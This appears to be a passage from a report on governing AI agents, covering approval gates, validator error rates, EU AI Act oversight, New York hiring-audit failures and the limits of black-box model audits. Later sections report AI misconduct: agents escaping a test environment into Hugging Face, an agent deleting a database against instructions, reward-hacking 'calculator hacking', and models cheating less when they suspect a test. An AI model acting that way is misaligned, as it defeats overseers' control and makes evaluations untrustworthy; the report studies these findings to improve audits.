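Al Shehri also compared a gate with checks that run after release. A monitor that examined a tenth of the outputs found 10 errors, and a complete check found the same 104 as the gate. Neither check prevented any errors, so the errors still cost 1,270 units, the same as with no checks. The gate reduced that cost by 82%, to 230 units.

Later checks get a zero because the comparison assumes they cannot prevent or repair anything. This makes it a fair guide only for actions that nobody can undo. A bank, for example, can often cancel a suspicious payment, so a check that finishes within the reversibility window could recover part of the loss without making anybody wait.

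Counting all 104 errors as prevented may also overstate the gate's benefit. The gate blocked only 99 outputs, so at least 5 of those errors received remediation instead. If remediation meant releasing the output with a warning, someone still had to read the warning and act on it.

### When the gate itself breaks down

Al Shehri also measured the effects of failing open and failing closed at three failure rates.

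| Requests that meet a broken gate | Fail-open: released unchecked | Fail-closed: correct outputs denied | Ratio, open / closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 57 | 57 | 4.52 / 3.62 |
| 1% | 575 | 574 | 4.48 / 1.29 |
| 5% | 2,863 | 2,855 | 4.29 / 0.34 |

Failing open looks much better because errors are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, the 575 unchecked releases include only about one error that the gate would have caught, a loss of 10 units. Failing closed denies 574 correct outputs, a loss of 574 units, so it would be the better policy only if one missed error did more damage than about 570 wrongly denied transactions.

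That condition is quite plausible for some actions. A forged order for €62,000 could easily cost more than 570 short delays to orders for printer paper. The calculation also assumes that breakdowns are random. An attacker who can crash the gate will do it just before sending a bad request, so the share of errors among the unchecked requests will be far higher.

A company can choose different policies for different requests. Al Shehri suggests failing closed for requests with serious consequences and open for the rest, although the paper does not test this. The purchasing company could program its ordering tool to refuse orders of €50,000 or more whenever the gate is down. This rule has to be in the tool because a broken gate can't sort the orders. If only one of several checks fails, the gate can continue with the others. After repeated timeouts, a circuit breaker can apply the chosen policy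 immediately, so that each new request doesn't have to wait for another timeout.

### False blocks and missed faults

A working gate also sometimes blocks what it should allow and allows what it should block. Prifti and colleagues measured the trade-off between these two errors by simulating three validators that were right only half the time.

| Policy | Good tasks refused | Bad tasks approved |
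|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 87.6% | 1.6% |
| Two must approve | 64.9% | 6.1% |
| One approval is enough | 52.5% | 10.5% |

Even the most lenient policy refused half the good tasks, because a single "blocker" is enough to stop a task. Most useful validators would be far more accurate, but their errors still add up. If three independent validators each approve 95% of good tasks, a rule requiring all three to approve will refuse 14% of good tasks (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14).

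The cheapest policy depends on what share of tasks are bad. With the fraud gate's costs, where a missed error costs ten times as much as a false block, requiring all three simulated validators to agree is cheaper than accepting a single approval only if more than about 28% of tasks are bad. If a missed error cost a thousand times as much as a false block, the threshold would be 0.4%. A company therefore needs rough estimates of both costs and of how often its agent goes wrong before deciding how strict to be.

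Adding validators helps less if they make the same mistakes. Prifti and colleagues describe this with the formula

miss rate = ρm + (1 − ρ)mᴷ,

where m is the probability that one validator misses a fault, K is the number of validators, and ρ is the share of cases in which they all have the same blind spot. The formula assumes that a fault gets through only if every validator misses it.

If three validators each miss 20% of faults and fail independently, the probability that all three miss the same fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they have identical blind spots, the miss rate stays at 20% and the second and third validators add nothing. If they share a blind spot in 30% of cases and fail independently in the rest, the miss rate is 6.6%. Using five validators instead of three then lowers it only to 6.0%, while adding two more sources of delay and false blocks.

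The researchers' simulation matched the formula, but it generated its validators from the same assumptions, so it doesn't show how large ρ is for real models. Three copies of one language model with different prompts probably have a lot in common. The purchasing company would probably gain more from combining different kinds of checks, such as a comparison of amounts in code, a language model that reads the order and a manager who knows the supplier.

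### Can a check improve the work itself?

Besides preventing harm, a control can help an agent finish more tasks if the agent gets a chance to correct what the check rejects. Prifti and colleagues saw this in their bug-fixing experiment. Apart from the comparison with a simple check-and-retry program, they separately scored only three versions of the agent on the 191 bugs. The agent fixed 50.3% on its own, 50.3% with written instructions and 67.0% with the engine. In three smaller runs of 94 to 98 bugs each, its fix rate was 14 to 20 percentage points higher with the engine than with written instructions.

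The engine scored lower, at 60.7%, in the comparison with the simple program, apparently because that scoring ran in a different environment. The simple program did about as well, so a company that only wants better bug fixes can build it instead. The engine's guarantee that no agent skips the check has to justify its additional cost.

The comparison also gave the checked agent more attempts, up to four per task, and between 40% and 90% of tasks, depending on the run, needed at least one retry. Some of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than from the rule. The checked agent could still be good value. If each attempt cost $1 and every bug took all four, 100 bugs would cost $300 more, plus the cost of the checks. At the higher success rate, that would produce about 17 extra fixes, at roughly $18 each before the cost of the checks.

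Prifti and colleagues also argue that the process helps more than a better model does, but their comparison can't show that a process makes up for a weaker model. On 94 bugs, the cheaper of two DeepSeek models fixed 69.1% with the engine, while the more expensive one fixed 48.9% without it. The cheaper model also did better when neither had the engine, so it was not the weaker model on these bugs.

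The engine helped a clearly weaker model, OpenAI's small open gpt-oss-20b, less than written instructions did. The model fixed 9.1% of 99 bugs on its own, 19.2% with written instructions and 14.1% with the engine. In 47 cases it used up all its retries. Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps only if it can find a better one. Otherwise, the company pays for more failed attempts.

The written instructions helped this weak model although they had done nothing for the stronger ones. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, found a different pattern in simulated healthcare administration. A long written procedure did not reliably help weaker models, but one sentence telling one of them to verify that its changes had been saved raised its successes from 2 to 4 out of 20. The long procedure did help Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with requests for insurers to approve treatment,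 raising the number it completed from 6 to 10 out of 25. It completed 17 when given a description of what a finished case required, written for each case from the applicable policy.

These samples are small, and two extra successes out of 20 could be chance. The long procedure also made some models worse at other tasks. But a sentence in a prompt takes almost no effort to write and test, so it makes sense to try one before building a retry loop to improve an agent's work.

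## Can built-in controls replace committees and documentation?

The strongest argument for replacing review boards and written policies with gates, traces and tests is that a document can't stop an action. PocketOS had told its agent not to run destructive commands, and the agent deleted the database anyway. A gate checks every order, including those placed at night, and a coded rule runs in less than a millisecond. An agent that places 100 orders a day will place about 3,000 between monthly board meetings.

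Late reviews also give developers a bad incentive. Barbara Sondag, a privacy lawyer at the software company Intuit, compares them in an opinion piece for IAPP to a tollbooth at the end of a highway. Product teams learn to show the lawyers something so close to finished that changes would cost too much. Sondag's team turned its rules on data use into automatic checks, so developers can find out before writing any code whether they may use a dataset. She reports that this made reviews of low-risk cases 80% faster.

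Sondag, who led that work, gives neither the original review time nor the number of mistakes before and after. The figure also covers only low-risk cases, and somebody had to decide which ones qualified.

Besanson doesn't claim that SARC makes lawyers or boards unnecessary. SARC can show that a system followed its specification, but not that the specification reflects the law. People also still have to ensure the quality of training data, evaluate models before launch and deal with regulators.

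Code also can't settle what a system should be used for. The purchasing agent's program doesn't determine whether the company should also use the agent to rank job applicants. For AI in courts, Besanson suggests a hard rule that the system only advises and a judge decides. Engineers can enforce that rule, but whether it is justified depends on what a society wants from its judges.

Somebody also has to accept the risk that remains. With a €50,000 threshold, the agent handles smaller orders alone. If it places 500 of them a month at an average of €8,000, and 1% are mistakes, about €40,000 a month goes into bad orders. A person with authority over that money has to accept the loss or pay for more checks. The trace can show which rule released each order, but a person has to defend that rule if the owners later ask why the company took the risk.

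A language model could help with some of this work, for example by drafting an interpretation of a law. But if a court rejects the interpretation, the company is responsible for having relied on it.

### From Article 14 to a line of code

Besanson traces how one rule in the AI Act becomes a running check. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and can disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". The article specifies no amount of money or deadline.

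The company first has to agree on what effective oversight means for purchasing. In Besanson's example, it means that a manager must decide on a large order within a set time. After consulting its lawyers and its purchasing manager, the company defines "large" as €50,000 or more and sets the time at 600 seconds. The engineers then turn the €50,000 threshold into the gate's predicate.

The table shows who decides at each step, and what record a careful company would keep.

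| Step | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | EU legislators | The published Act |
| Agreed reading | Lawyers, compliance staff, purchasing and engineering | A signed memo with the reasons |
| €50,000 and 600 seconds | The head of purchasing, with legal advice | An approval that explains both figures |
| Predicate | Engineers | Versioned code and test results |
| A single order | The gate, then a manager | An entry in the trace |

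Besanson calls each step "mechanical given the preceding step", which is true of the code but not of the thresholds. Two companies could agree that large orders need approval, but one could set the threshold at €20,000 and the other at €100,000.

The agreed reading is also narrower than Article 14, which refers to any particular situation, because this rule gives people a say only over large orders. Nobody can hold the €12,000 order before it goes out. To cover smaller orders, the company would need another control, such as a stop command or an agreement with suppliers that it may cancel within an hour. The 600-second limit is also questionable because the company based it on how long suppliers hold their quotes, and a manager who needs 20 minutes to compare the quotes properly can't exercise much oversight in 10 minutes.

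Some of Article 14's requirements can't be written as predicates. For example, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and remain aware that they may trust its output too much. A trace can help a supervisor notice a problem, such as a manager approving 200 orders in a row after four seconds each, but somebody has to read the trace and talk to the manager.

The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, so the company would be applying Article 14 voluntarily. A regulator is then unlikely to correct a poor interpretation, which makes the company's own review more important.

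### Why a rule needs an owner and a review date

Besanson recommends that every predicate, threshold and response have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a change history. These details seem bureaucratic for a single comparison of two numbers, but each answers a question that the code can't:

- The owner is the person who must act when the law or the business changes. Without one, a manager who notices a bad threshold has nobody to tell.
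- The approval record distinguishes a decision from an accident. If an investigator finds a threshold of €500,000, the code won't reveal whether the board raised it or somebody typed an extra zero.
- The effective date determines which rule applied to an old order. If the company lowered its threshold to €40,000 on 1 June, an auditor who applied the new figure to May's orders would report violations that never happened.

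The change history lets an investigator find the earlier versions. A rule also needs a date for its next review, because an outdated rule produces no error message. For example, if prices rise by 20%, an order that used to cost €45,000 will cost €54,000 and need approval. More orders will then reach the managers although nobody has changed the policy, and busy managers may no longer keep up.

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, expresses the need for continual review as a condition that must hold at every time t:

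cₜ ∈ A(Sₜ).

Here cₜ is the complete system at that time, Sₜ is its specification, and A(Sₜ) is the set of systems that satisfy Sₜ. The system can stop meeting the condition without any change to its code if the data it receives change or a regulator changes the requirements.

A company is exposed if no gate enforces its written policy or if the gate applies an outdated rule, but the first problem is easier to detect. If the policy requires approval for amounts of €50,000 or more and nothing enforces it, an auditor who compares the invoices with the policy will find the violations.

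Now suppose the company has a working gate and opens an office in London, where the agent starts ordering in pounds. The gate still compares the number with 50,000 without checking the currency, so an order for £49,000, worth about €56,000, goes out without approval. The trace correctly records 49,000 as below the threshold, and an auditor who repeats the comparison will get the same result. The company has broken its own policy even though every entry in the trace matches the specification.

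Besanson describes a similar case in which a predicate reflects a 2024 interpretation of Article 14 that later court decisions have superseded. The system would be "auditable but not compliant". Coded rules also repeat an error every time, whereas a human approver might have noticed the pound sign. But once somebody discovers the error, the company can correct it in one place and use the trace to find every affected order.

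### Which documents a system can produce

A well-designed system can generate much of its own documentation. Alenezi defines a complete version as the combination of code, data, feature definitions (the formulas that turn raw data into a model's inputs), model, prompt and computing environment. Development tools can record each of these automatically, except the true version of an external model.

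The system can also produce test results. Alenezi describes a validation gate, which decides from a sample of test cases whether a new version is good enough to release. The gate is statistically sound at level δ if

P(gate accepts | version fails the specification) ≤ δ.

Suppose the specification allows the purchasing agent to choose an unsuitable supplier in at most 1% of cases, and the company sets δ at 5%. If the gate accepts only versions that make no mistakes in the test, the test needs 299 independent cases, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Software can run the cases and store the results, but people still have to justify the 1% limit and judge whether the cases resemble the company's real purchases.

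People therefore have to write down, before launch, the system's intended use, what it must not do, the reasons for its thresholds, and the risks the company has accepted. A language model could read the code a year later and write a convincing justification for the €50,000 threshold, but it might give a reason that nobody had at the time.

*Deploying Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Prabhune and Berndt, 2024) is a field study that includes both kinds of document. The researchers built a pilot chatbot for an IT company whose support staff had to search through manuals and release notes for many product versions. The chatbot retrieved relevant passages and sent them to OpenAI's now-obsolete GPT-4 Turbo to write an answer. It logged each question, the titles of the retrieved documents, and the answer. The researchers often traced irrelevant answers to the search returning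 the wrong passages, rather than to the language model.

The decision to launch was harder to automate. After the trial, 7% of users considered the chatbot ready, 13% wanted minor changes, 52% wanted some improvements and 28% wanted significant ones. A gate could check whether a set share of users, such as half, were satisfied, but a person would have to choose that threshold.

Prabhune and Berndt involved the legal and compliance teams from the beginning, partly because their chatbot sent company documents to an outside provider. They recommend version control for prompts, regular audits, and a review board to choose between external and in-house models. But they evaluated only the chatbot, not the governance, so they didn't measure how long reviews took or how many problems the reviewers caught.

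### How well do committees and documents work?

New York City provides unusually detailed evidence. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has restricted software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias and they have given the required notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). They must also publish a summary of the audit results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as the first law in the world to require bias audits for commercial products and to make companies publish them.

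The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) searched for every available audit up to early November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies. An industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Not all such software falls under the law, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, which *Null Compliance* calls "null compliance".

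The published audits also had serious gaps. Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity, and leaving them out can hide a disparity. In the example above, suppose 20 more women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The true selection rate for women would be 40/120, or 33%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below the 0.8 line if the audits accounted for missing data.

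The researchers also had trouble preserving the evidence. Employers and auditors often replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved it properly. The city kept no public archive that they knew of, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the documents. A city website with built-in controls could solve this problem by requiring a standard format, rejecting incomplete tables and keeping every version.

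The city's own reviews were weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an investigation by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents, which evidently contained enough information to raise concerns. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It mostly waited for complaints before it acted, yet 75% of the investigators' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it.

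Better software would have helped with the phone calls and the incomplete tables, but not with every weakness. The law applies if an employer relies only on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. A program can't easily tell how much a score influenced a recruiter. Legislators also chose not to set a minimum impact ratio, so a gate has no legal limit to enforce, and an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool.

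A later state audit of how the city governs its own AI found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That number doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out. An automatic inventory of software and network traffic could find some of them.

Other fields have similar gaps. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their AI models. Developers completed the training section most often and the limitations and evaluation sections much less often. Software could have filled in many of the evaluation results, but someone who knows the model has to explain its limitations.

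Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals to study predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of falling ill. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. The survey does not show whether a review committee would have made these checks more likely. Nobody seems to have compared similar AI projects with and without a review committee.

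### What the human part costs

Companies have to rely on forecasts because few costs have been measured. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission put the cost of human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for an organisation that uses such a system.

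The last figure seems low for a busy agent. If a manager's time costs €60 an hour, €8,000 pays for 133 hours, or 1,600 five-minute decisions, which is about six per working day. The purchasing agent in the queueing example escalates 10 orders an hour. Over 250 eight-hour days, that makes 20,000 decisions and takes about €100,000 of managers' time, not counting the cost of spare capacity to keep the queue short.

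An approval gate can therefore create a lot of human work. A company can reduce that work by raising the threshold or giving the managers better information, but it then has to justify the higher threshold or pay to collect the information. Alenezi reviews research on building data management and governance into software development, and concludes that the direction of the change is clear but its size is "insufficiently quantified". Companies don't yet have a good basis for predicting how much review time they would save by moving their rules into code.

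### Who judges the controls?

The team that builds a gate often also tests it and reports whether it works. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that an organisation can't govern itself in this way. Sawaf mainly criticises AI developers, whose safety teams work for the company that profits from the model, while outside regulators depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Sawaf proposes a separate body that judges the system's behaviour as it runs, has access to the system's internals, and opens its own decisions to inspection.

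Internal controls do provide some governance, since a company's own gate can stop a €62,000 order regardless of who wrote it. Sawaf's objection to internal controls is more convincing on the question of whether the gate is good enough. Developers have a reason to report success, and even honest developers tend to repeat their mistakes. An engineer who forgot about pounds when writing the gate will probably also forget them when writing the tests.

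An outside judge, however, needs access and expertise as well as independence. New York's law requires independent auditors, but employers hire them, and Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. The city department was independent of the employers but still found only one problem in 32 audits. Similarly, the bank regulators couldn't assess the risk models disclosed under Basel II.

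The purchasing company could ask its internal auditors or an outside firm to submit test orders, such as one for £49,000, two related ones for €30,000 each, and one from a supplier on a sanctions list. The testers should have their own read-only copy of the trace and report to the board rather than to the head of engineering. The person who sets the threshold shouldn't earn a bonus for placing more orders.

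### Microsoft's attempt to connect policy and code

Microsoft has designed a scheme that links committees' work to controls in running systems. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes the scheme's four functions as policy, control, visibility and proof. They apply across nine areas, including data, security, identity and agents.

In the purchasing company, a committee would write the policy that large orders need approval, and engineers would turn it into a control in front of the ordering tool. The trace would show what the agents did, and test results and audit reports would go back to the committee as proof that the control works. The scheme includes a gateway between agents and their tools, where a company can add authentication, usage limits and logging without rewriting the agents. The gateway gives the controls a common route, which is the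 hardest part to add later.

Microsoft (2025) had already described a similar division of labour for its AI development platform, Foundry. Governance teams define what is required and why, and Foundry handles how it is done. Compliance officers receive the test results and can approve a system, require changes or start another review. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* announced tools that enforce controls, test them with simulated attacks and check that every agent in a company has them.

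Such a system should make it easier to find policies that nothing enforces, because a missing control would show up in the report. It would help much less with an outdated rule. The £49,000 order would pass a control that is in place and works as specified, so the compliance report could show no problems. Somebody would still have to notice that the rule ignores currencies.

The scheme also doesn't solve the independence problem. A company that adopts all of it gets its controls, its tests and the report on both from the same vendor, which may also host the model. The company could reduce its dependence on the vendor by letting an outside auditor copy the traces and place its own test orders. InfoQ's description includes no measurements of how many violations the scheme prevents or how much review time it saves.

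## What can an audit of the integrating system show about an external model?

An auditor who places test orders with the purchasing company can inspect every gate and rule in the integrating system. The model that proposes the orders runs on the provider's computers, so the auditor can examine only what the company sends there and what comes back.

### Where the company's view ends

For every call, the company can record the text it sent, the settings it requested, the reply, the model name the provider reported, the response time and the charge. The company measures some of these itself but relies on the provider's report for others. For example, it knows that it requested a temperature of zero, but not whether the provider applied it.

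The company usually can't see:

- the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its replies
- the training data
- any instructions the provider adds to the prompt, and any filters that screen requests or replies
- routing between models, such as sending easy requests to a cheaper one
- the numerical precision, which a provider can lower to save memory at the risk of changing some answers
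- the model's full reasoning, which the provider may shorten or withhold

Suppose that one Tuesday the agent starts recommending more expensive suppliers. The trace shows the same prompt, price lists, settings and model name as on Monday. The company can repeat Monday's requests many times to establish that the replies have changed and that its own system didn't cause the change. But it can't tell whether the provider updated the weights, edited a hidden instruction or routed the requests to another model.

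The provider can't see everything either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a developer's own teams have the deepest technical access, but outsiders often observe behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. The provider doesn't know whether the forty workstations arrived or the supplier was suitable, so the company may find faults that the provider's tests missed.

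### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. In the purchasing example, they would support different claims:

- With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and read outputs. This supports claims about behaviour, such as "the model chose an unsuitable supplier in 12 of 3,000 test requests".
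- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible words. The auditor could then say that the model was almost evenly split between two suppliers.
- White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the values the model computes while processing an input) and the ability to train the model further. It supports claims about which internal processes affect a choice, and about abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out.
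- Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. It supports claims about how the provider built the model, for instance that the training data included one supplier's advertising.

Some APIs return word probabilities, so their customers have slightly more than black-box access.

Information about how a provider trained a model can't replace tests of the model itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the same training data can produce models that behave very differently, because the result also depends on the training method and the starting weights.

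Auditors sometimes have to work without testing the model. In one case, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, with testers getting more information as their access to the model deepens.

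### Four kinds of claim

How far an API-only audit can be trusted depends on what it claims.

| Claim | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| How the whole system behaves on tested cases | No test order of €50,000 or more went out without approval | Strong |
| How the model behaves inside this system | With the company's prompt, the model chose an unsuitable supplier in 12 of 3,000 test requests | Good, within the limits of the sample |
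| Which model it is | The provider served the version it named | Weak |
| Why the model behaves as it does, or how the provider trained it | The model prefers large suppliers because of its training data | Almost none |

The claim about large orders is strong because the auditor can read the gate's code as well as test it. If every order has to pass the gate, no reply from the model can release an order of €50,000 or more by itself, even if the provider changes the model. Smaller orders go out without a person's approval, so their quality depends much more on the model, and the company has the weakest assurance about them.

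A finding about how the model chooses suppliers applies only to the model, prompt and price lists in use at the time of the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and says every finding should state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. The purchasing company can repeat its audit whenever it edits the prompt, but it may not notice when the provider changes the model.

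The model name in a reply is weak evidence of the model's identity because the provider's software supplies that name. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, since a hidden instruction can determine its answer. Statistical tests that compare its replies with those of a known model can give better evidence.

An auditor can partly explain the model's behaviour by changing one input at a time. Suppose two suppliers offer the same product on the same terms, and the auditor swaps their names in 100 price lists. If the model keeps choosing the same name after the swap in 80 of them, the name affects the decision. But the auditor can't tell from this whether the preference comes from the training data, a hidden instruction or something else. According to Casper and colleagues, explanations based on black-box access alone are often unreliable.

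Cen and Alur give an example of a cause that was easier to find from inside the company. Around 2017, one of the formulas Facebook used to rank posts gave a reaction, such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Users could see which posts appeared in their feeds, but the weighting became public only in 2021, when a whistleblower disclosed it.

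### Is the fault in the model or in the wrapper?

An auditor who tests the whole purchasing system tests the model together with its wrapper, which is everything the company has built around it. A filter in the wrapper can hide a fault in the model. The model might often propose suppliers on the sanctions list, but no such order goes out because the filter blocks them all. A poor prompt can also create a fault. If the prompt says to "prefer established partners", the model may ignore a cheaper newcomer that it would otherwise have chosen.

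The auditor should therefore send the same cases to the API directly, without the company's prompt and filters, and compare the results.

| Result in the whole system | Result from the API directly | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | No fault in this case |
| Correct | Wrong | The wrapper prevents or hides a fault |
| Wrong | Correct | The wrapper causes the fault |
| Wrong | Wrong | The fault lies with the model, the provider's own additions or the test case |

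The direct request must still include the price lists, because the model can't choose a supplier without them. If the two results differ, the auditor can restore the wrapper one part at a time until the result changes. A complete trace makes part of this work easier, because it contains the proposals that the gate refused.

The auditor needs to run each case several times because the model's answers vary. Suppose a fault appears in one run out of ten, with or without the wrapper. If the auditor runs the case once each way, there is an 18% chance (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) that one run fails and the other succeeds, which would look like an effect of the wrapper.

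A direct test also changes the model's surroundings, which can matter a great deal. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave after its release by having it write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. For a kind of cheating they call "calculator hacking", they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

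Most of their largest errors, including this one, appeared to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that didn't respond realistically. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. An auditor who gives the model a simplified ordering tool could get a similarly misleading result.

Even a direct test can't separate the model from what the provider has put around it. An API refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run a copy without the provider's filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared a model from the Chinese company Moonshot running on Moonshot's service with its filter on and running on another company's computers without it. But the model's reasoning mode was on in the filtered setup and off in the unfiltered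 one, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. The purchasing company can't run even this comparison if its provider keeps the weights private.

### What 3,000 successful tests can rule out

Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 independent test requests and the model never proposes an unsuitable supplier. The calculation behind the 299-case test before launch also gives the 95% upper bound, the failure rate p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

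(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

When every test passes, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates the highest failure rate compatible with that result. A failure rate of 0.1% is therefore still compatible with the perfect result, and it would produce about 1,000 failures in a million calls. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't establish that.

A test of this size can easily miss a real problem, such as the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. At 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about one case on average, and about 35% of such samples would contain none. A million replies would contain about 350 cases.

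To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the auditor would need 300,000 tests without a failure. Running them may be affordable, but judging the results at one minute each would take a person 5,000 hours. A program could judge them instead, but its mistakes would limit what the audit can show.

The calculation also requires the tests to be independent. If the auditor writes 100 purchase requests and makes 30 slightly different versions of each, the model may handle all 30 the same way. In the worst case, the audit contains only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million calls.

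The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. If the auditor tests orders for office equipment and the agent later buys chemicals, the 0.1% bound doesn't apply to the chemical orders. Deliberately difficult tests help auditors find faults, but they don't measure how often faults occur in normal use.

Williams and colleagues compared replaying conversations with running OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

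The purchasing company can use the same method because its trace contains real requests and price lists. Recorded tool responses can replace the live tools as long as the model makes the same calls as before. If it calls a tool for a price that nobody requested at the time, the auditor has to simulate the response.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. It scored each model by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models from the same company did better than older ones. The benchmark measures only whether a model can recognise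 a test when asked, not whether it would then change its behaviour.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in real use.

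Telling a model what the test measured made a significant difference, but telling it only that it was in a test did not. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured shifted the model's success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose. For example, a purchasing agent might assume that an obstacle in a test is there to measure its persistence, and ignore a warning that it would normally obey.

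Another experiment found a more worrying effect, with a model cheating less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts agents to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result tentative. It doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the test measured.

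A customer may not be able to tell from a model's replies whether it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic can also measure signs of test awareness inside its models, which a customer with only an API can't do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked these internal signs to a choice the model made. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no indication of how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

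The problem has already prevented at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's outputs too often mentioned that it might be in a test.

The purchasing company can make its tests harder to recognise by using old requests, with their real supplier names and untidy wording, instead of invented ones. In the study by Williams and colleagues, replayed conversations made models suspect a test about as often as real use did, and far less often than traditional tests. The auditor can also run the same cases with and without a line announcing the test. A difference would be a warning that the model may behave differently in real use, but finding none wouldn't rule this out, because the model might have suspected a test both times.

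### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Its main advantage is that it produces evidence about the system people use. The developer also doesn't have to reveal its code or weights, and auditors can use the same test for different models. They can also test situations that haven't happened yet, such as a supplier going bankrupt halfway through an order.

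They also compare such an audit with one of human recruiters, who could hide their real preferences when observed. They write that the results from an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. This claim is too strong, because the 2026 findings on test awareness show that a model can also behave differently in a test. Their argument about relevance still holds if the auditor uses the company's own account and settings, since another account might receive a different version of the model.

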